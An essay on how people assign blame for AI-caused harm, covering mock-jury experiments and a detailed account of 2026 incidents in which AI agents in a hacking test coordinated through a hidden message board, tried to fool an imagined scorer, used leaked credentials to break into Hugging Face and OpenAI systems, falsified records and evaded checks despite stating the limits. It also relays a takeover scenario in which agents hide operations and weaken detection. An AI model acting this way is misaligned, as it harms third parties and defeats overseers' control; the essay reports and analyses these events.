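The general public may have only a weak tendency to blame the human in a shared-control car. When Awad and colleagues showed realistic newspaper articles about such crashes to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the human received only about 2.6 points more blame than the machine. Actual news coverage may shift more blame onto the human. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which neither the driver nor the Autopilot system braked, rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter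 film, but investigators found no evidence of this.

People may also overestimate what a human monitor can do. Drivers who supervise an automated system tend to lose track of what is happening on the road, and may need more time to recover than an emergency allows. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports that people blame these drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided, which broadly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

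## Mock-jury experiments on who takes over the blame given to an AI

People in these experiments often gave a machine a good deal of the blame, but an American court can't act on blame given to a machine. In a negligence case, the jury divides the fault between the parties in percentages, and the judge turns the percentages into money. If the loss is $100,000 and the jury puts 10% of the fault on the victim, the victim can recover no more than $90,000 in most states. Most such disputes never reach trial, but *Tort law decision making psychological and legal perspectives* notes that trial decisions give negotiators a framework, so jurors' habits also affect settlements.

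The jury can't assign an AI system any percentage of fault, because the system isn't a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares it to a dog, which the law treats as an object even though it can injure people. A juror who thinks the office assistant was 30% at fault for the lost archive therefore has to assign that 30% to another party, and the verdict won't show that the juror blamed the assistant. To observe this shift, Nguyen and colleagues let people blame an AI and then took that option away.

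### Four stories and three rounds

Their 199 American participants each judged two of four stories, in which somebody loses $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and shares recordings of "her" crying for help. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet despite its warning to see a doctor first, and adds a weekly fast that his friend suggested. The fasting puts him in hospital.
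- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website. It finds the server full and deletes old order records without asking, but most of them belong to an electronics shop that shares the server and kept no backup.

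Each story has a victim, a user, a deployer and an AI system. After training in the three tests of legal fault (causation, foreseeability and a lack of reasonable care), participants divided 100% of the fault three times. In the first round, they could assign some of it to the AI. Before the second round, the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and removed it from the list. Before the third round, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money.

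### Who blamed the AI

About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of the two stories they judged. They faulted the AI in 97 of 389 individual story judgements (25%).

How often participants blamed the AI varied widely by story. They gave it some fault in 40% of records for the leaked manuscript and 37% for the data loss, but only 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. Participants evidently paid attention to what the AI had done. In the kidnapping story, nobody could tell whether the scammer had used the AI's recording, and in the weight-loss story, a doctor testified that the AI's diet was safe.

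In a written explanation of the data loss, one participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone. This participant saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35% and pointed out that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

### Two ways to measure blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that the AI's fault moves to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. They measured it against two standards for where the fault should have gone.

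The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share, much as an employer answers for an employee's negligence. Let V, D and U be the shares of the victim, deployer and user, with 1 and 2 marking the round, and let A be the AI's share in the first round. Then:

Absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = A − (D₂ − D₁)

The proportional measure is stricter about what counts as leakage. A juror might just cross out the AI and scale up the other three shares until they total 100, without changing any opinion about how those three compare. American courts commonly do the same with the share of a defendant who can't pay. Only a departure from these scaled-up shares counts:

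Proportional leakage = [V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − A)] + [U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − A)] = 100D₁/(100 − A) − D₂

In the first round, three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Scaling up the first three shares to total 100% gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. The table shows what each participant did in the second round. Its last column assumes that each defendant pays only for its own share and that the user has no money.

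| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 | $30,000 |

P167 moved all of the AI's blame to the deployer. P099 scaled up the other three shares, explaining that the people and the company should share the responsibility. P033 took 10 points from the deployer as well as the AI's 15, and divided the 25 between the victim and the user. "Leakage" doesn't describe this very well, because it looks more like P033 changed their mind about the company than looked for somewhere to put the AI's fault.

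### Where the fault went

The researchers ignored deviations of up to one point, or up to a tenth of the AI's original share if that was larger. By the absolute measure, fault shifted to the user, the victim or both in 71 of the 97 records where the AI had been blamed (73%): to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. By the proportional measure, which can't be applied to two records where the AI had all the fault, it shifted in 26 of 95 (27%).

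The gap between 73% and 27% comes from a disagreement over whether an AI system is separate from the company that runs it. If the AI is a separate wrongdoer absent from court, P099's answer is sensible, and only 27% of the records shifted fault from the deployer to the user or victim. If the AI's conduct is the company's conduct, P099 reduced the company's fault by 8 points. The data can't show which view is right, but a victim loses money either way, so the absolute measure is the better guide to what leakage costs.

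Both figures have a weakness in how their formulas handle jurors who give the deployer no blame in the first round. For these jurors, fault leaks by the absolute measure unless they later start blaming the deployer, and it can't leak by the proportional measure because the deployer's share can't fall below zero. About a quarter of the AI-blaming records come from the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, which the researchers wrote so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm. These stories probably push the 73% up and the 27% down.

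The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Participants saw their earlier answers, so they probably did not forget them, but some may simply have changed their minds.

The shift of blame to the user resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame. It can happen even when people are told about the company. In the bank-hacking experiments, Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed the user less once the story included a developer. But Nguyen and colleagues listed the deployer from the start, and the user's share still rose in 48 of the 97 records. The victim's share rose in 40, which the crumple zone doesn't explain, since most victims weren't operating anything. Other participants readily blamed the company. One wrote that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear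 the burden".

### Seeing a mind in everyday AI hardly predicted blame

Nguyen and colleagues found little sign that participants who saw more mind in AI gave it more fault. Such a pattern would be expected if people blame an AI because they see a mind in it. After the third round, participants rated the AI systems they use in daily life from 0 to 100 on planning, self-control, pain and pleasure. The fault they had given the AI correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 with perceived experience (−0.04 to 0.26). Both intervals include zero, and even their upper ends indicate only a weak relationship.

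Joo, by contrast, raised blame on an AI by giving it a human biography. The two results are compatible because Joo varied the AI that similar people read about, while a correlation shows whether people with different opinions of AI assign different amounts of blame after reading about the same AIs. A biography could make everybody blame an AI a little more even if their general opinions of AI made no difference.

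Participants were also told to answer the survey about systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rather than the ones in the stories. Someone may consider ChatGPT a poor planner and still think that the AI on the shared server made a decision. Unlike Joo's participants, they were also applying a legal checklist they had just learned, which leaves less room for a vague impression that the machine was like a person to affect their judgments.

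The scales may also help explain the weak correlation. The two agency questions didn't agree especially well with each other (a reliability of 0.60, where 1 is perfect), and 66% of participants rated both pain and pleasure at 0. Nearly two-thirds had assigned the AI no fault in either story. So many zeros leave little variation to correlate. But poor measurement of agency probably isn't the whole explanation, since the standard correction for it would raise the correlation only from 0.12 to about 0.15.

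Whether people are asked about AI in general or the AI in the story seems to matter most. People's general tendency to humanise things, which Petersen and Almor measured with a questionnaire, also did not predict how much responsibility they gave Dr. AI. Most of the studies that did find a relationship had participants rate the mind of the particular machine that had done the harm, although blaming the machine may have influenced those ratings. A poll on whether chatbots have minds therefore probably won't predict well whom the same people will blame for a particular incident.

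### Whether a machine can be blamed at all

People's beliefs about whether a machine can properly be blamed may matter more. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people about an AI that rejected a job applicant or failed to recognise a patient's condition as urgent. Participants separately rated the blame on the AI, its developer and its user from 0 to 6, and explained their answers. Some explanations treated the machine as a proper target of blame, while others dismissed the idea or said that the machine had only followed its programming. A statistical model accounted for 44% of the variation in blame on the AI when it included these types of explanation, and about 3% when it did not.

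The 44% is partly circular, because someone who has just given an AI the maximum rating will naturally explain that the AI is to blame. But the explanations suggest that people disagree about whether blaming software makes sense, as well as about how much blame it deserves, which would fit the large number of mock jurors who gave the AI no blame.

Participants who accepted blaming the machine also blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did, by about 0.3 points. So when participants rated the two separately, blame again did not shift away from the company.

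In some versions, the AI explained that it had rejected the applicant, or classed the patient as non-urgent, because she was a woman. This raised blame on the developer and the user but had almost no effect on blame for the AI. Under the Path Model, people should blame an agent more when it acts for a bad reason, but participants apparently took the sexist reason as evidence about the people who had built and used the system. Lima and colleagues also told some participants that the AI had learned without explicit rules from its developer, but this barely changed how autonomous they thought it was.

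### The Path Model and legal thresholds

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the Path Model on the victim, deployer and user. For each party, participants answered the model's yes-or-no questions about cause, intention, duty and capacity. The parties were then ranked by these answers, from those who caused nothing to those who caused the harm intentionally. The full rule required higher-ranked parties to get at least as much fault as lower-ranked ones, parties with the same rank to get shares within 10 points of each other, and parties that caused nothing to get little or no fault. The rule held in about 45% of records.

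The Path Model seems useful for predicting who gets more fault, but not how much more. Among parties who had caused the harm unintentionally, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault in 84% of second-round pairs, compared with 58% if the same shares were shuffled at random. Parties with identical answers received similar shares in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance. The result for order may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because participants answered the questions just before dividing the fault, which could have prompted them to reason as the model describes.

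The third round tested whether jurors bend their findings to get the result they want. Some states have rules with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Only 10 of 258 records (3.9%) from participants who learned such a rule crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) from those who learned rules without one. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to keep the compensation, but otherwise repeated the earlier explanation. No participant mentioned the money when explaining a crossing.

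These jurors worked alone, typically for about 48 minutes, from one-paragraph stories. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up, so those who finished were probably unusually patient readers. Real jurors hear lawyers dispute the causes and then must persuade one another. Deliberation might stop leakage if someone asks why the victim's share has gone up, or spread it if whoever raised the share argues well. Real jurors also never get a round where they can assign fault to the AI. The experiment is good evidence that people who blame an AI don't automatically transfer its fault to the company, but it can't show how often this would change a verdict.

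### Whom people would make pay

Many people want to punish machines without giving them the means to pay compensation. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked 3,315 Americans about harm done in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a person. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated the punishment deserved at 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the person. They rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at 0.54. Most opposed letting machines own assets, which they would need to compensate anyone, and doubted that punishment would deter them. Participants were more hopeful that machines could learn from their mistakes, so some who chose "punishment" may have had something like reprogramming in mind.

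Half the participants read that the machine or person was "completely autonomous" and half that a human supervised it. Autonomy slightly increased the responsibility participants gave the machine. It also reduced the supervisor's responsibility and increased that of other parties behind the machine, such as its manufacturer. Seeing a machine as autonomous may therefore shift responsibility from the person supervising it to the company that made it.

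When people are asked who should pay for harm caused by AI, they expect both the user and the developer to pay, and the developer to pay more. *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2023) found this by asking 572 people how much each should pay in 37 cases. Lima and Cha (2025), in *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm*, report that the developer's share was the largest in most cases.

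This result may be compatible with the finding that mock jurors moved an AI's fault to users and victims, because the two studies asked different questions. Participants in the payment study decided how much users and developers should pay in damages, so they had no occasion to assign a share to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues asked only about fault and, as courts generally do, withheld information about which party could afford to pay. A juror who wants the developer to pay most of the damages can express that only through the percentages of fault.

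## What the containment incidents of 2026 show about the systems' behaviour

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to work out from logs what the agents had done and why. Two employees of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period, including the company's response, and Hugging Face has described what happened on its servers.

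### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, a test that gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

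OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Many of the tasks were impossible. On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that it could never get the flag by using its assigned flaw. It had noticed other agents using the same internal store of software packages, so it left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

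Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without using the assigned flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to get the flags accepted. One agent with a large computing budget sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work.

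On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on the company's machines. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part, and about 700 did over the whole attack.

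Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in a timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. It found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and it found no access to other customer content.

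### Actions, written reasoning and motives

The evidence about the agents has three layers. Recorded actions are the commands they ran, the messages they sent and the files they copied. Written reasoning is the text a model produces while it works through a task. Motives, which people infer from the actions and the reasoning, are the least certain of the three.

The main actions are well established because two companies recorded them separately. When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face on July 20, both companies had found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account the attacker had used for storage. The agents also tried to evade automated security checks and falsify records of their own actions, apparently to fool automated systems rather than people. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they studied.

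The models wrote out their reasoning before they acted, but that reasoning may differ from what caused the action. It is still better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. The agents wrote openly about cheating, which suggests they were not writing to impress a reader. However, the public has seen only a small selection of this reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts, so many of the published "thoughts" are paraphrases.

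Accounts of the agents' motive changed once outsiders could read their reasoning. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous attacker, but the company could not identify the model. After learning about the test, Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. In its first account on July 21, OpenAI (2026) likewise described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". This was a reasonable inference from the agents' actions, since they had broken into a site that might hold the answers and copied files related to the test.

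Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the flags and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The researchers had an AI system analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals, and an agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
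| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they note that an agent looking for records might have wanted either answers or clues about scoring. The earlier account therefore seems incomplete rather than false. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online, though it also mentions attempts to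 trick the evaluator.

The actions alone could not have shown the agent's motive, because an agent copies a file in the same way whether it wants the answers or the marking scheme. People who hear only what an AI system did have to guess its motive.

### Whether the agents knew it was out of bounds

In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking and may not have considered its work cheating. A Hugging Face employee had pointed out that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it requested only a simulation. This is good evidence that the agent was not trying to cause damage, but weak evidence about whether it recognised that it had no permission to be in those systems.

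The agents' reasoning suggests they knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues often found such statements and saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. They searched only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't tell from these how many of the 700 agents recognised the limit.

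Agents that recognised the limit only occasionally changed what they did. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected on ethical grounds. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

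For someone applying the Path Model of blame, this is stronger evidence of intent than anything in the office story, because the assistant there had no information that the archive was the only copy, while at least some of these agents had stated the relevant limit before crossing it. An observer who thinks software can understand norms would have grounds to call the intrusion intentional. One who thinks it can't might reply that the models had learned to write about ethics without learning to act on what they wrote. Restraint was rare, which gives that reply some support.

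### How much the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the agreed scope left out the models' training, the company's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

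The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Nobody could read that much in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the internal model at all.

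Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that its summaries made the agents look better motivated, more impressive or better coordinated than they were. This problem is less likely to affect the message counts and direct quotations than the explanations of why particular agents did things.

### What people did and failed to do

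Similar behaviour had appeared earlier in training at OpenAI. According to the company's technical report, agents in training had started leaving each other notes in the package store in May, when they needed files they could not reach. Some training tasks also rewarded cheating. In one, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Unauthorised probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs for the internal model.

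The test made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these 198 (22%) made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI still gave some agents enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

Isolation was weak because agents in separate sandboxes shared the package store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. Staff also had several warnings:

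- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and other cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents running ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
- **July 5:** After the package store crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They replaced it and fixed the flaw behind the takeover, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board.
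- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The agents built a new message board the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier, and estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments after the incident, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its coding product cut the model's tendency to attack outside systems during the test to less than 1% of the previous level. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but the results fit Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's point that a model's behaviour depends partly on how people set it up.

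Others made mistakes too. Users had left credentials where anyone could find them, and a customer of the cloud company Modal had left a service open, which the agents used as a base. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that Hugging Face's monitoring had linked signs of the attack but did not page anyone in time.

OpenAI learned what its agents had done about a week after the attack ended. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI learned from an alert that agents had also broken into its internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff found the link to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI announced it the next day.

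That was quick once the company knew, but the public did not learn how the agents had behaved in May until a conference in August. The full report followed on August 26 and still omitted the exact prompt given to the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### Incidents involving Claude models

Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developer intended. The models had discounted evidence that their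 surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment.

A mistaken belief about being in a simulation could excuse some of this, but it does not explain a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute. During a July test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person maintaining it. The institute found that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though its answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. The institute treated the case as an alignment failure, and Anthropic called the conduct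 "a severe form of dishonesty".

Replaying a scenario is a stronger test than reading a transcript because researchers can change one fact and see whether the behaviour changes. In these replays, a model's stated view of an attack poorly predicted whether it would carry one out.

### Goals and feelings

The agents' actions at Hugging Face qualify them as goal-directed in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense. They worked around obstacles for days, divided up the work and abandoned approaches that did not help. For example, the agent that assigned much of the work sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software used in the test. When they found none, it seemed to pursue the attack less.

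The imaginary scorer is even better evidence that Dennett's intentional stance is useful here. The agents tried to get past a check that did not exist, and someone who knew only how OpenAI had designed the test could not have explained why. Their behaviour makes sense if we treat them as wanting a passing score and believing the check was real.

OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing, and they chose means that their instructions ruled out. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, choosing a harmful means was enough for people to blame an AI heavily. But the agents' planning was less orderly than the word "swarm" might suggest. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and joined in because they hoped to find something interesting.

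There is much less evidence about whether the agents had feelings. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the message board. Another, under pressure to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances, wrote an "emotional check" and noted what its "gut" advised. People write this way when they are excited or reluctant, and a model trained on human writing could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. The investigators asked seven questions, none of them about feelings, so they did not look for evidence that could show whether the agents felt anything.

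The agents' apparent generosity is also hard to interpret. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, and described this as altruistic. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and it believes the unofficial cooperation grew out of that training. Some of the volunteers also thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one wrote. Another agent used the word "permadeath" when approving such an experiment, but the word referred to an agent losing the software it needed to complete its task.

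If "wanting" means only having a goal that guides behaviour, the agents wanted to pass the test, and some wanted to help each other pass. The listed reasons for joining the attack do not include a wish to hurt Hugging Face or to be free of human control. But the investigators were not asked to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

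## How experts interpreted the same incidents

After OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on August 26, 2026, commentators on the Hugging Face attack had the same evidence but disagreed about what it meant. Some described the agents as pursuing their own aims and took the attack as a warning about more capable systems. Others denied that the agents had aims and blamed the training, the testing or the company. A few were willing to write that the agents "wanted" things, but only because such words help predict what software will do.

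### The dispute over "agent civilizations"

Much of the argument was about "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations", an essay the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on August 29. It retells 129 pages of technical reports as the story of three "civilizations" of agents at OpenAI. The first began leaving messages during training in May, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third, which ran on a newer model, took over a research cluster inside OpenAI. Patel compares one coordinating agent to Philip of Macedon and the next to Alexander the Great. He describes the agents as "giddy with excitement" when they find the message board and calls those that gave up their own chance of passing "brave comrades".

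Critics responded within a day. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, lists three objections: that the human terms went beyond the evidence, that they drew attention away from the company, and that they encouraged people to grant AI systems unearned moral standing. Patel replied in an addendum that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" when the behaviour made no sense without them. He said readers could call the agents "programs" but should still ask whether smarter models might manipulate the training of their successors.

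This defence applies to only some of his wording. "Coordinated" and "tried to fool the scorer" summarise what the agents did, but "giddy" adds a feeling that doesn't make their behaviour any clearer.

Venkatesh Rao, in an essay written with AI assistance, calls this "narrative overcompletion". A real resemblance brings a familiar kind of story to mind, and people then mistake details of the story for details of the evidence. For example, an agent that uses the last of its computing budget on an experiment that can only help others resembles a soldier volunteering for a dangerous mission, but the resemblance isn't evidence that the agent felt loyal or feared death.

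Rao also separates three claims that both sides tend to merge. Nobody has shown that the agents invented a final goal. They clearly made their own plans, and they seem to have organised themselves to some extent by dividing up work and setting rules. Rao thinks alarmed commentators are too quick to treat planning as a sign of civilization, while sceptics too readily infer an ordinary security failure from the absence of a new goal.

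### Warnings about more capable systems

Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reacted in July, before outsiders had read any of the agents' reasoning. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), he called the attack "a warning shot to not make them smarter" and said that heeding it would probably require global collaboration. His warning is about capability and doesn't depend on the agents having wanted anything beyond a passing score.

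Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in a passage that Patel quotes that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier, when single agents had typically edited tests or looked up answers. Cotra feared that another jump in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The agents might then recruit later models and weaken the systems meant to detect the operation. Cotra expected agents to be able to set up such an operation within about six months.

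Cotra offers no scale for measuring progress towards a takeover, so the 50% is an impression of how far along we are rather than a probability. The later steps also require people to keep supplying computing power and handing over work without noticing anything wrong. Cotra acknowledged that these agents had made little effort to hide from people, because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. But the evidence for the first step is fairly good, since OpenAI's staff did not notice a message board for weeks.

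In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander agreed with those who said that the AI had only done what it was told, but said that safety researchers had always expected things to go wrong this way. In their best-known thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the world into paperclips. Alexander argues that early language models mostly imitated human text, but companies then trained them to complete tasks, and rewarding success gave them goals related to success.

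Alexander wrote this when everyone still thought the agents had been looking for an answer key. They turned out to be mainly investigating the scorer, but that hardly affects the argument, since fooling a scorer is another way to succeed at a test.

### Whether following code rules out having goals

The neuroscientist Anil Seth made the most absolute denial, in a post that went through Dwarkesh Patel's essay phrase by phrase. He wrote that agents do not experience time or anything else, that they do not assume, want or figure out anything, and that they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". Marcus (2026) reprinted the post with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

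Seth's list mixes claims about experience (being giddy, experiencing time) with claims largely about agency (assuming, wanting, figuring out). A chess program also does only what its code makes it do, yet it reliably pursues checkmate, so following code doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour. Someone could reply that real wanting requires consciousness, but that needs an argument beyond the fact that agents are software.

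The agents expected somebody to check how they had got their flags, so they held back some that would have passed. Water only runs downhill to the first hollow, so it is also a poor comparison. Olson's *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* uses the comparison of a virus, whose complex workings a scientist could also describe as a human drama. But a virus, unlike the agents, does not change its behaviour after reading a paper about how it will be scored.

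Seth's case is stronger on feelings, because the agents' excited messages are very weak evidence of them. But "They do not experience anything" is still more certain than the evidence allows. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that nobody knows whether it is possible to build a conscious artificial mind. The typical AI researcher in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought it very unlikely that any AI system already had subjective experience, but did not rule it out.

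Seth argued that the language matters because it distracts from lax testing, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. The history of this incident counts against the second reason, because the investigators improved on the companies' first explanation by attributing to the agents a false belief that a strict scorer existed. A reader commenting on Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, pointed out that this explanation can be tested, since it predicts that agents without that belief would not have done many of the same things. OpenAI could check by truthfully telling a new group of agents that only the flag counts.

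### Training, incentives and alarm

Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, wanted people to focus on the companies. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes a post in which he wrote that talk of agents wanting to escape "points attention at the wrong problem and the wrong solution". He argued that researchers at AI companies are in a race, and that anything that slows them down, including security, works against their strongest incentive. In his view, the agents were solving the kind of problem that people had repeatedly trained them to solve.

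In *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Cybernetic Forests), Eryk Salvaggio called the agents "stochastic flocks". The phrase comes from "stochastic parrots", a label for language models that suggests they recombine text without understanding it. Salvaggio pointed out that the 1,200 agents were largely one model run many times. Running more copies gives more chances to catch a mistake, but the copies can also all make the same one. He compared the engineers to the builders of a pinball machine, who are responsible for knowing how its levers interact.

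In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport described the mechanism as a fairly simple program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. The model produces plausible text, but a plausible plan may still break rules that any junior engineer would understand. Newport likened giving such a loop hacking tools and letting it run for days to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, the owner is at fault.

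The dog comparison helps explain why the owner is to blame, but it is a poor argument against agency. A dog jumps the fence because it has aims of its own, and people still hold the owner responsible. Goedecke makes the same point with a human example. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, the company would still be responsible, even though interns have minds.

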